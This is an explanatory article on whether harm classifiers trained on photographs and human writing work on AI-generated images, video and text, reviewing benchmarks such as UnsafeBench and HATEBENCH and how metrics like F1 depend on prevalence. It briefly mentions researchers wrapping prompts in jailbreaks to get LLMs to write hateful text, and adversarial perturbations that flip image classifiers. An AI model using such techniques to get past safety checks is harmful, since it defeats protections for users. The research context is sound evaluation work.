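# Do harm classifiers trained on real media generalize to AI-generated media?

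## What harm classifiers are and how a change of source can affect them

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an image or a piece of text as harmful or harmless, or assigns it to a category of harm such as sexual content, violence or hate speech. Social media companies run harm classifiers on what people post. Generators are models that produce images or text, such as text-to-image models and large language models (LLMs), and the companies that build them run harm classifiers on their output. Many widely used classifiers were trained on photographs and human writing, but they now score a great deal of AI-generated material. How well they work on that material is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how the two kinds of media differ and partly on what one measures.

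Harmful items are rare among user uploads. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, roughly the share of content that breaks that rule, as 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Meta credits the fall to LLMs it deployed to close gaps in enforcement.

Several checks may screen what goes into a generator and what comes out. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, LLM-based checks screen the request before it reaches the image generator. A separate model then examines the text and images that go into the generator, and the finished picture before the user sees it. The safety documentation for OpenAI's video generator *Sora 2* describes similar screening of prompts, video frames and audio transcripts.

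Developers also use harm classifiers to clean training data. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of image classifiers, notes that LAION, a provider of very large web-scraped image collections, ran two harm classifiers over its own datasets. Researchers use them to label data as well. *ShieldCLIP* (September 2026), a paper on making image-text models safer, labels a generated training image unsafe if either of two older classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, flags it, and safe otherwise. If both classifiers miss the same harmful generated images, those images are labeled safe in the new dataset.

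### The main designs

NudeNet is a nudity detector. Its developer trained it on roughly 160,000 automatically labeled images without starting from a pretrained model, so everything it can learn about nudity has to come from those images.

A design that needs less compute adds a small component, called a head, to CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers (embeddings) in a shared space, where an image lies close to text that describes it. According to Qu and colleagues, the popular versions differ mostly in the head. LAION's NSFW_Detector feeds the CLIP embedding into a small neural network. Q16 starts with the embeddings of two sentences, "This image is positive" and "This image is negative", and adjusts them on 2,941 labeled images until each lies near the images with that label. A new image then gets the label of the nearer sentence. The filter built into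 the image generator Stable Diffusion compares each image with the embeddings of 20 concepts, such as "nude" and "sex", and blocks it if it is too close to any of them. MultiHeaded is unusual because its developers trained it only on generated images, 800 of them. It has five heads, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images.

Text classifiers are commonly fine-tuned encoders. A developer takes a pretrained language model that turns a passage into numbers, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and continues its training on comments that people have labeled. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hate-speech detectors, lists several classifiers of this kind, including Detoxify and Meta's LFTW. It also covers two hosted services, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation, but doesn't give the architecture or training set for either.

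The newest design is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and an instruction and answers in text, or an LLM that does the same for text alone. A developer can use such a model just by prompting it. Qu and colleagues prompted each VLM three times per image. The first prompt only asked it to classify the image, the second added definitions of the harms, and the third also told it to forget its own definition of unsafe. They used a small text classifier to turn the answers into labels, counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe", and took the majority label. A developer can also tune the model for the job, as OpenAI did when it trained its image monitor to reason about the intent of a prompt and about content policies. Older designs remain in use because these models are slow and expensive to run. In the 2024 benchmark, classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time,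 took about 50 minutes and cost about $20.

These designs can classify the same images very differently. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labeled 400 generated images and settled their disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion filter matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, the MultiHeaded classifier on 73.5%, and a hosted service, the Moderation API, on 89.2%. The filter probably scored lower partly because it covers only sexual concepts, while the labels covered more than sexual content. The MultiHeaded classifier scored below the Moderation API even though it was trained on generated images. The comparison included no photographs, so it doesn't show whether any of the three does worse on generated images than on real ones.

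### How the data can shift

Write x for an item, y for its harm label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and s for its provenance, that is, whether a camera, a person or a particular generator made it. A body of media is then a joint distribution p(x, y, s). A developer who trains on human-made media alone (real-only training) draws examples from p(x, y | s = human). When the classifier moves to the output of some generator g, its inputs come from p(x, y | s = g). Any difference between these is a distribution shift, and since the joint distribution factors in two ways, the difference can enter at several points:

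p(x, y | s) = p(x | s) · p(y | x, s) = p(y | s) · p(x | y, s)

In covariate shift, the distribution of items, p(x), changes, while p(y | x), which describes the right label for a given item, stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photos and then applied to cartoons. In moderation, the counterpart would be a classifier that enforces a ban on gore in photographs and paintings alike, but was trained only on photographs and now receives generated pictures in the style of oil paintings. The standard correction weights each training example by p_new(x) / p_train(x), so that examples resembling the new data count for more. It fails if the new data include items that had no chance of appearing in training, because their weight would have to be infinite. This may be the case when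 a classifier trained only on real media is applied to a generator's output.

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Harm becomes more or less common, but harmful items look as they did before. Meta reports that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and attributes the rise to real-world events. This is approximately label shift, though new events presumably bring some new imagery too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that label shift also changes p(y | x). By Bayes' theorem, an ambiguous picture is less likely to be harmful in a stream where harm is rare, even if the rules for what counts as harmful stay the same.

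Concept shift occurs when the rules, or people's reading of them, change, and p(y | x) changes as a result. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta rewrote its hate-speech policies to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. The same post could be a violation before the change and acceptable after it. Smaller changes can have a similar effect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes a rise in several of the company's prevalence figures largely to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which changed how reviewers labeled the samples. Generated media raise a similar problem, because a scene that would be unsafe as a photograph may or may not be unsafe as a painting. Qu and colleagues call this an open question and chose to label images by content and intention, regardless of form. A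 team that took form into account would label the same pictures differently and so measure a different error rate for the same classifier.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a decomposition that shows where provenance comes in. They split an item into core features, which carry the label, and attributes a, which need not. Then

p(y | x) = [p(x_core | y) / p(x_core)] · [p(a | y, x_core) / p(a | x_core)] · p(y)

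Let a be provenance. If harmful and harmless items with the same core features are equally likely to be AI-generated, the middle term equals 1 and provenance drops out. If most of the harmful training examples came from a generator, the term rises above 1 for generated items with a harmful label, and the classifier can use provenance as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but isn't part of what the label means. In real-only training, the attribute value "AI-generated" never occurs, so the classifier must rely on whatever core features it learned from human-made media. Yang and colleagues call handling such unseen values attribute generalization. After training more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms, they found that existing methods for making classifiers robust help with some of the types of shift they studied but not others.

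### What the metrics measure

Most harm classifiers output a score and flag an item when the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). F1 doesn't count the harmless items that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged, so some studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes.

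All of these depend on the threshold. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) applied five reasonable rules for choosing a threshold to a single set of scores from one model. Recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 and precision from 0.70 down to 0.35. A prompted VLM often gives a verdict without a score, and the wording of the prompt then partly serves as the threshold. In the 2024 benchmark, GPT-4V's F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across the three prompts.

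AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. On generated media, a classifier can fail because it ranks items poorly or because its threshold is badly placed. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction for comments that mention particular identity groups, and the same reasoning applies directly if the group is "AI-generated items".

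Suppose harmful photographs score around 0.8, harmless photographs around 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. If harmful generated images score around 0.5 and harmless ones around 0.1, the classifier misses every harmful generated image, so its recall on them is zero. It still ranks the harmful generated images above the harmless ones, with an AUC of 1.0, and lowering the threshold to 0.4 separates harmful from harmless images for both sources. If the harmful generated images instead score around 0.2, the ranking among generated images is still perfect, but they fall below the harmless photographs, and no single threshold works for both sources. The platform would need a threshold for each source and would have to know which source an image came from. A worse case is that harmful and harmless generated images both scatter between 0.1 and 0.5, because then no threshold can separate them.

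Borkan and colleagues propose a separate AUC for each of these situations. The first uses only items from the group and falls when the classifier ranks those items poorly. The second compares harmful items outside the group with harmless items inside it, and falls when the classifier wrongly flags the group's harmless items. The third compares harmless items outside the group with harmful items inside it, and falls when the classifier misses the group's harmful items. F1 at a default threshold cannot distinguish these problems, which need different remedies. Setting a new threshold takes a modest number of labeled examples, while fixing poor ranking requires retraining the model or using another one.

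F1 has a further weakness, which is that it moves with prevalence. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the relation. With recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence π,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a classifier with recall 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.15 scores 10,000 items from streams that differ only in their share of harmful items.

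| Prevalence | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,400 of 4,000 | 900 of 6,000 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 850 of 1,000 | 1,350 of 9,000 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 0.2% | 17 of 20 | 1,497 of 9,980 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

In every row, the classifier catches the same share of harmful items and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones. F1 still drops from 0.82 to 0.53 as prevalence falls from 40% to 10%, so a gap of that size between a set of photographs and a set of generated images does not necessarily mean that the classifier got worse. The prevalence in the bottom row is close to what Meta reports for violent content on Facebook. At that prevalence, a classifier that looks respectable on a benchmark would be wrong about 99 of every 100 items it flagged.

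The prevalence of harm in published test sets varies with the source. In the dataset that Shen and colleagues built, 1,079 of 1,501 usable samples from GPT-3.5 were hateful (72%), against 321 of 1,047 from GPT-4 (31%). The classifier in the table would get an F1 of 0.89 on the GPT-3.5 samples and 0.78 on the GPT-4 samples, purely because of this difference in prevalence. But its macro-F1 would be 0.83 on both, because the hateful share of one set is close to the non-hateful share of the other. Shen and colleagues report macro-F1, so a large difference between those LLMs in their results would be harder to attribute to prevalence.

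Brabec and colleagues add that a change in prevalence can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1. It is safer to report recall and the false-positive rate separately for each source, since neither depends on prevalence, or to report AUC. But AUC averages recall over all false-positive rates, including rates far too high for any platform to tolerate.

### Harm, provenance and the ideal test

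Whether an item is harmful and whether it is AI-generated are separate questions. A generated picture of a kitten is harmless, while a phone video of a real assault may break rules on violence. A provenance detector predicts whether an item is AI-generated, regardless of its content. In OpenAI's image product, a monitor checks for harm, while C2PA metadata and the invisible SynthID watermark separately record where the picture came from.

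Provenance detectors can help show whether a harm classifier's inputs have shifted. The textbook chapter on distribution shift points out that a model trained to tell old inputs from new ones gives a measure of how far p(x) has moved. If no model can separate photographs from generated images, there is no covariate shift. But even when detection is easy, the harm classifier may work as well as before, because the differences may lie in fine texture that a nudity classifier ignores. For some categories, provenance is part of what the label means. A convincing picture of a politician under arrest, for example, may be deceptive precisely because it is not a real photograph, so a classifier that responds to provenance there is not necessarily making a mistake.

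The ideal test of how source alone affects a classifier would use pairs of real and generated versions of the same content, including both harmful and harmless pairs. The same people would label both versions under the same written policy, without knowing which was which. The prevalence of harm and the labeling standard would then be the same for both sources, so any remaining difference in the classifier's output would come from the change of source.

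Using the same labelers matters because labelers don't always agree. Shen and colleagues had three annotators, whose agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect was 0.96 for text from GPT-4 and 0.61 for text from OPT, an older model from Meta. When agreement is that low, some of a classifier's apparent errors are really disagreements about the label.

Pairs also make the statistics simple. Baygin and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for comparing two classifiers' decisions on the same items, and the same arithmetic works for one classifier on two versions of each item. The test uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If the classifier flagged only the real version in 30 harmful pairs and only the generated version in 10, the test statistic would be (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10, a result that chance alone would produce less than once in 500 trials. Calculating an AUC for each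 version from the same pairs would also show whether the classifier had become worse at ranking items or only its threshold was wrong for generated media.

Such pairs are hard to make because a generator asked to redo a picture tends to alter its content. Qu and colleagues came fairly close in a small case study. They took 40 unsafe real images, used Stable Diffusion to repaint each in six strengths of oil-painting style, and rearranged each into three sizes of grid. They then discarded the cases where the content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. All the originals were harmful, so the study could not reveal new false alarms on harmless pictures. The classifiers had also labeled every original correctly, so their accuracy could not rise on the variations.

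## Benchmarks that compare real and AI-generated images

UnsafeBench, which Qu and colleagues posted in 2024 and published at CCS, a computer security conference, in 2025, is the most detailed comparison of harm classifiers on real and generated images. They ran eight classifiers on about 5,000 images from the web and about 5,000 from a gallery of generated pictures, and concluded that classifiers trained only on real images perform worse on generated ones. Their scores support this for some classifiers and some kinds of harm, but many of the score gaps between the two sets arise at least partly because one set contains more harmful images than the other.

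### The UnsafeBench dataset

Qu and colleagues took 11 categories of harm from the content policy of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. They turned the policy's definitions into search terms and had a language model add ten examples per category, which gave 158 keywords. They ran these keywords through two search engines. One covers LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from webpages, and supplied the "real" images, though "human-made" would be more accurate because webpages also contain posters, drawings and memes. The other is Lexica, a gallery where people publish pictures they have made with text-to-image models. After removing duplicates, they had 5,815 real and 7,117 generated images.

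Three of the paper's authors labeled the images. Two of them marked each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable, a label used mainly for images too blurry or garbled to judge. Where they disagreed, the third gave a label and the majority decided. In a second round, they assigned each unsafe image to the category it violated most. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several labelers beyond chance, was 0.47, which is usually called moderate. It was almost the same for real images (0.49) and generated ones (0.46), so unreliable labels are unlikely to explain a gap between real and generated images.

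The researchers dropped the images marked as not applicable, which made up 29% of the generated images and 13% of the real ones. A platform can't drop such images, and they may be hard for classifiers too. The final dataset has 5,060 real images, 1,832 of them harmful, and 5,086 generated images, 2,216 of them harmful.

### Scores by source

Most of the older classifiers cover only a few kinds of harm, so Qu and colleagues scored each one only on the categories it was built for. Sexual content allows the widest comparison, since seven of the eight classifiers cover it. LLaVA and InstructBLIP are open VLMs that the researchers prompted the same way as GPT-4V. As a reference point, the table's last row gives the F1 of a program that flags every image, calculated from the dataset's counts.

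| Classifier (sexual images) | Harm-labeled training images | F1, real | F1, generated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | undisclosed | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW_Detector | real | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | real | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| MultiHeaded | generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| LLaVA | general-purpose VLM | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |
| InstructBLIP | general-purpose VLM | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
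| GPT-4V | general-purpose VLM | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| Flagging every image | none | 0.817 | 0.757 | −0.060 |

The two classifiers known to have been trained on real images score lower on generated images than on real ones, as does the Stable Diffusion filter. MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, scores higher on them. It does worse than the Stable Diffusion filter and NSFW_Detector on real images but better than both on generated ones. All the classifiers scored the same images, so differences in content or prevalence between the real and generated sets can't easily explain this change in ranking. The change is the best evidence in UnsafeBench that the source of the training images matters.

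MultiHeaded's result is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. LLaVA improves even more than MultiHeaded, without having been trained to recognize harmful generated images. MultiHeaded was also trained on images from Stable Diffusion and similar models, and most of Lexica's images come from Stable Diffusion. Its high score may therefore show only that a classifier does well on images from generators it has already seen, rather than on generated images in general.

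Across all 11 categories, GPT-4V's F1 score is nearly the same on real images (0.712) and generated ones (0.707). InstructBLIP's rises from 0.520 to 0.589, and LLaVA's from 0.426 to 0.634. The changes within individual categories are much larger and go in both directions. The next table shows the ten remaining categories for the two classifiers with the broadest coverage, GPT-4V and Q16, which was trained on real images. Each cell gives the value for real images first, then generated images.

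| Category | Harmful share | F1 of flagging every image | F1 of Q16 | F1 of GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 22% → 10% | 0.354 → 0.178 | 0.641 → 0.336 | 0.556 → 0.254 |
| Harassment | 24% → 20% | 0.392 → 0.330 | 0.517 → 0.416 | 0.706 → 0.635 |
| Violence | 39% → 45% | 0.565 → 0.619 | 0.693 → 0.612 | 0.774 → 0.712 |
| Self-harm | 14% → 24% | 0.245 → 0.382 | 0.421 → 0.521 | 0.557 → 0.613 |
| Shocking | 27% → 72% | 0.421 → 0.835 | 0.630 → 0.836 | 0.724 → 0.875 |
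| Illegal activity | 56% → 50% | 0.718 → 0.664 | 0.681 → 0.497 | 0.897 → 0.701 |
| Deception | 50% → 18% | 0.667 → 0.302 | 0.762 → 0.384 | 0.827 → 0.422 |
| Political | 41% → 76% | 0.586 → 0.861 | 0.271 → 0.597 | 0.605 → 0.909 |
| Health | 21% → 53% | 0.352 → 0.691 | 0.144 → 0.615 | 0.405 → 0.621 |
| Spam | 45% → 33% | 0.621 → 0.499 | not covered | 0.718 → 0.171 |

Q16, which was trained on real images, scores much lower on AI-generated images than on real ones for hate, but much higher for shocking images and health, so generated images are not harder for it in every category.

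### How much prevalence explains

In eight of the nine categories Q16 covers, its F1 score is higher on generated images than on real ones if harmful images are more common in the generated half, and lower if they are rarer. GPT-4V follows the same pattern in 10 of 11 categories, counting sexual content, and violence is the exception for both.

The dependence of F1 on prevalence could produce this pattern. In terms of recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence π,

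F1 = 2rπ / (π + rπ + f(1 − π))

For shocking images, Q16 scores 0.630 on real images and 0.836 on generated ones. This rise could occur without any change in how well Q16 recognizes shocking images, because a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.27 on both sources would score 0.63 on the real images and 0.84 on the generated ones. Flagging every generated image would also score at least as well as Q16 does on that half.

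For hate, the effect of prevalence can be checked more directly, because Qu and colleagues published error rates for the two sources combined. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. (GPT-4V's rates and the dataset's counts give an F1 of 0.422, close to the published 0.423, so the published scores do seem to be based on these counts.) If Q16 had the same error rates on each source, its F1 would still fall by 0.17, from 0.60 on real images to 0.43 on generated ones. The observed drop was 0.31. For GPT-4V, the calculated drop is 0.21 and the observed drop was 0.30. Prevalence therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of Q16's drop on hate and about two-thirds of GPT-4V's.

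No such error rates are available for the other categories, and many combinations of recall and false-positive rate give the same F1. But the formula does limit how far F1 could fall from the change in prevalence alone, if a classifier's two rates stay fixed and it does no worse than random guessing. For sexual images, the largest possible fall is from 0.833 to 0.777 for the Stable Diffusion filter, from 0.783 to 0.728 for NSFW_Detector, and from 0.650 to 0.611 for NudeNet. The first two actually fell about 0.05 further than that. With roughly 500 images from each source, the standard error of a difference in F1 is about 0.02 to 0.03, so the extra 0.05 is probably real but not certain. NudeNet fell only 0.015 further, which could easily be chance.

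Some drops in F1 are clearly too large for prevalence to explain. On illegal activity, prevalence alone could have lowered GPT-4V's score from 0.897 to 0.871 at most, but it fell to 0.701. Q16's score could have fallen from 0.681 to 0.632, but it fell to 0.497. On generated spam, GPT-4V's F1 of 0.171 implies that it caught no more than about one harmful image in nine. The policy defines spam as unsolicited bulk content, which is hard to recognize in a single image without knowing how it was distributed, so the labels may be part of the problem.

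Violence gives the fairest comparison because the harmful share is similar among real and generated images. It is slightly higher among generated images, which should have raised every score slightly. Q16 and GPT-4V instead scored 0.08 and 0.06 lower on generated images, while the other three classifiers that cover violence scored higher. MultiHeaded rose from 0.247 to 0.533, LLaVA from 0.413 to 0.632, and InstructBLIP from 0.606 to 0.629.

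A difference in prevalence can hide a drop in performance as well as create the appearance of one. Harmful images make up 36% of the real half and 44% of the generated half, so a classifier that worked equally well on both should have a somewhat higher F1 on the generated half. If GPT-4V had caught 80% of the harmful images in each half, with the same false-positive rate in both, its F1 would have risen from 0.712 on real images to about 0.75 on generated ones. But its F1 on generated images was 0.707, so it probably did perform slightly worse on them.

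### Other differences between the two halves

The same keywords returned different content from LAION-5B and Lexica. Searches for shocking content returned mostly harmless images from LAION-5B and mostly harmful ones from Lexica. For hate, the share of harmful images was more than twice as high in the LAION-5B results as in the Lexica results. LAION-5B reflects what people put on webpages, while Lexica reflects what users of image generators chose to make and publish, which depended on their tastes and the generators' restrictions.

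The Health category shows how this can affect a score. Q16's F1 of 0.144 on real images implies that it caught only about a tenth of the harmful ones, if it did no worse than random guessing. On generated images it must have caught at least 44%. Prevalence can't explain that improvement, but subject matter might. The policy counts any picture about the treatment or prevention of disease as a violation, even an ordinary photograph of a vaccination. Q16 learned to separate morally negative images from morally positive ones, so it wouldn't be expected to flag such a photograph. The generated pictures of illness may be grimmer. If that explains the improvement, Q16 would do as well on equally grim photographs.

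Qu and colleagues group the Stable Diffusion filter with NSFW_Detector and NudeNet when they look for reasons classifiers do worse on generated images, but their overview of the classifiers doesn't list the filter's training data. So its drop from 0.833 to 0.727 can't be attributed to a lack of generated images in training. One possible cause is that some of the Lexica images passed through this filter when people generated them. The filter would then have blocked many of the images it can recognize, leaving the gallery with a surplus of the ones it misses.

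Qu and colleagues also found that the generated images had a lower signal-to-noise ratio and higher entropy than the real ones, meaning that they tended to be noisier and more complex. When the researchers plotted the images' CLIP embeddings in two dimensions, real and generated images fell into separate areas. Four of the five conventional classifiers take only the CLIP embedding as input, so the plot confirms that their inputs have shifted. It doesn't show how much of the shift comes from the images being generated, because the two sets also differ in subject, which affects embeddings too. The researchers did not test whether the classifiers made more errors on noisier images or on images further from the real cluster. When they clustered the misclassified images, they found many artistic depictions and many grids of small pictures among the generated ones, so they used oil-painting styles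 and grids in their case study.

Qu and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks. They took images that a classifier had labeled correctly and added perturbations too small for a person to notice, most of them designed to push the classifier toward the wrong answer. Averaged over four kinds of perturbation, six of seven classifiers kept the right answer less often on generated images than on real ones. Q16's rate, for example, was 41.7% on real images and 35.7% on generated ones. MultiHeaded had the largest drop, from 50.7% to 40.8%, even though it had been trained on generated images, so a lack of them in training doesn't fully explain why they are easier to attack. Four conventional classifiers also tended to be less confident about generated images, which put their scores closer to the threshold, where a smaller change could reverse the label.

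Scores also vary widely between datasets of the same source. Qu and colleagues ran GPT-4V on five outside datasets. Its F1 ranged from 0.532 to 0.991 on the four with human-made images, and its 0.577 on the generated one falls within that range. Some of the spread again reflects prevalence, since several of these datasets contain only harmful images. Even so, one real dataset and one generated dataset are weak evidence for a general claim about either source, especially when nearly all the generated images come from one family of models.

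UnsafeBench doesn't report separate recall, false-positive rate and AUC figures for real and AI-generated images, which would settle most of these questions. Without AUC, readers can't tell whether the Stable Diffusion filter ranks generated images poorly or just needs a different threshold for them.

### Later image benchmarks

Each image in UnsafeBench is labeled as real or AI-generated, so later papers could report results for each group separately. Several instead treat the benchmark as a single test. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (March 2026) and *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which study classifiers that adapt to changing content policies, each report one UnsafeBench score per model. In *T2ISafety* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, the researchers tested classifiers on the mixed UnsafeBench test set and on two single-source datasets, one of images from four text-to-image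 models and one of real images. The labels for the real images came from moral ratings, and the researchers left out images rated in the middle of the scale. Because this removes borderline cases, comparing the two datasets would partly measure how ambiguous each one is.

*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisionHarm-C, a benchmark of 650 real and 2,213 generated images in 15 categories, all labeled by hand. The generated images come from three generators, including the newer Flux.1-dev and Janus Pro, so the benchmark avoids UnsafeBench's dependence on Stable Diffusion. But the main results don't separate real from generated images. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4V, labeled 75.8% of all the images correctly, and the paper's own classifier labeled 91.3% correctly.

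The second dataset, VisionHarm-T, consists entirely of images from the web. GPT-4o did better on it than on the mostly generated set, scoring 83.4%. InternVL2.5, an open VLM, did much worse, scoring 53.4% against 75.1% on the mostly generated set. The two datasets use different categories, and software labeled one while people labeled the other, so neither gap is strong evidence about the effect of image source. The gaps do run in opposite directions, which is consistent with UnsafeBench's results.

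Larger collections of generated images exist, but they lack human labels. In *No Safe Dose*, a study of how training data affect image generators, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four classifiers on almost eight million generated images. Of the images the first classifier rated safe, 14.7% were flagged by at least one of the other three, 1.0% by at least two, and 0.1% by all three. Some disagreement is expected because the classifiers follow different policies. Still, with so little overlap, a benchmark of generated images would produce quite different results depending on which of these classifiers labeled them.

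### Video benchmarks

The closest equivalent to UnsafeBench for video is the benchmark in *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), which covers six categories of harm and has separate real and generated parts. The real videos come from social media, other websites and existing datasets. The researchers made the generated videos by giving captions of the real videos to text-to-video models and screenshots from them to image-to-video models. They also used prompts and images from existing collections of unsafe material. This matches the content of the two parts more closely than a keyword search does. The table shows each model's accuracy averaged over the six categories.

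| Model | Real videos | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.5% | 42.8% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37.8% | 41.4% |
| InternVL2-8B | 29.1% | 34.2% |
| LlamaGuard3V-11B | 24.6% | 26.7% |
| LlavaGuard-34B | 20.1% | 22.9% |
| Holmes-VAD | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| SafeWatch-8B | 72.6% | 72.0% |

All seven off-the-shelf models did slightly better on generated videos than on real ones. SafeWatch-8B, which Chen and colleagues trained on their benchmark's training videos, did about equally well on both. They write that its average performance is 18% lower on generated videos, but their tables show a gap of that size only for abuse, where accuracy falls from 71.3% on real videos to 53.3% on generated ones. They attribute the fall to generators that could not yet convincingly depict complicated behavior such as abuse. On illegal activity, the model's accuracy rises from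 64.8% on real videos to 76.2% on generated ones.

These results don't establish that generated video is easy to moderate. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) takes its evaluation sets from the same benchmark, and in those sets the real videos last 60 seconds on average and the generated ones six. A model that looks at a limited number of frames is much less likely to miss the harmful moment in a six-second clip. The benchmark's labels are also imperfect. Chen and colleagues had several AI models discuss each video until they agreed, with a stronger model such as GPT-4o as judge, and people checked only a sample. Nahin and colleagues reviewed some of the videos at random and found several with the wrong label.

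Nahin and colleagues tested newer models on 535 of the generated videos. GPT-5.4 averaged 59.1% accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 58.9%. These averages include safe videos as a separate category, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 94.0% of the sexual videos and 84.1% of the violent ones, but only 28.3% of those showing abuse and 16.4% of those containing misinformation. GPT-4o's accuracy on real videos in the earlier study was similarly low for these two categories, at 31.8% for abuse and 14.4% for misinformation. Both categories seem to be difficult whether the videos are real or generated.

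Nahin and colleagues' classifier averaged 82.9% accuracy on real videos and 76.7% on generated ones. However, they had used the real test videos, but not the generated ones, to discard training examples that didn't help the model. A classifier tuned this way should do better on the real videos even if generated videos were no harder to classify.

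## Hate-speech detectors tested on human and machine-written text

HATEBENCH (Shen et al., 2025), the main benchmark comparing the two, found that hate-speech detectors perform better on LLM-written text than on human-written comments, even though most of the detectors were trained on human writing. A reproduction a year later found the same ordering. But the human and LLM texts differ in much more than who wrote them, and in a comparable test most phishing detectors did worse on LLM text.

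### The HateBench dataset

Shen and colleagues had six LLMs (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT) write about 34 identity groups, such as Buddhists, refugees and people with hearing impairments. Of the six one-line prompts, three asked for something positive or neutral about the group, and three asked for something toxic, harmful or negative. Most LLMs tend to refuse requests for abuse, so the researchers sent each prompt on its own and inside each of two jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. They ran every combination three times, producing 11,016 responses.

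Three of the paper's authors labeled the responses using the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers attacks and demeaning language aimed at people because of their identity. Two of them labeled each response, and the third settled disagreements. Their agreement across all six LLMs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.846. After the researchers removed 3,178 refusals, 7,838 responses remained, 3,641 of them hateful.

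Shen and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and chose four popular detectors whose definition of hate matched their own. They added two versions of Detoxify and the hosted services Perspective and Moderation. The six open detectors were trained on human writing, including tweets, Wikipedia comments and sentences that people wrote to fool an earlier detector. Shen and colleagues describe Moderation as designed for text that GPT-3.5 receives or produces, so it may well have been trained on some LLM text.

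### Scores on LLM and human text

The human text came from Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), a collection of 39,565 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. The table gives the detectors' macro-F1 scores on human and machine-written text. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Recall, LLM text | False-positive rate, LLM text | Macro-F1, LLM text | Macro-F1, human text |
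|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.808 | 0.08 | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| Moderation | 0.896 | 0.19 | 0.852 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.845 | 0.19 | 0.825 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.867 | 0.22 | 0.821 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.895 | 0.31 | 0.785 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.858 | 0.28 | 0.782 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.814 | 0.30 | 0.755 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.760 | 0.29 | 0.730 | 0.543 |

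Every detector scores lower on the human comments than on the LLM-generated text overall, by 0.12 to 0.24. Scores vary a great deal between LLMs, but only two of the 48 combinations of detector and LLM, Perspective on GPT-4 and TweetHate on OPT, fall below the same detector's score on human text.

In these results, detectors trained on human writing were more accurate on machine writing than on human writing, which doesn't fit a simple loss of accuracy on machine text. The results don't show that LLM authorship makes hate speech easier to detect, because several other differences could produce the same gap.

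### Possible reasons for the gap

Shen and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings of 1,000 texts from each LLM and 1,000 from people. The human texts were more scattered and partly overlapped with the LLM texts, which the researchers think may be why detectors work on LLM text without having trained on it. Overlap could explain why the detectors' scores don't drop sharply on LLM text, but not why they are higher than on human comments, which should resemble the training data at least as closely.

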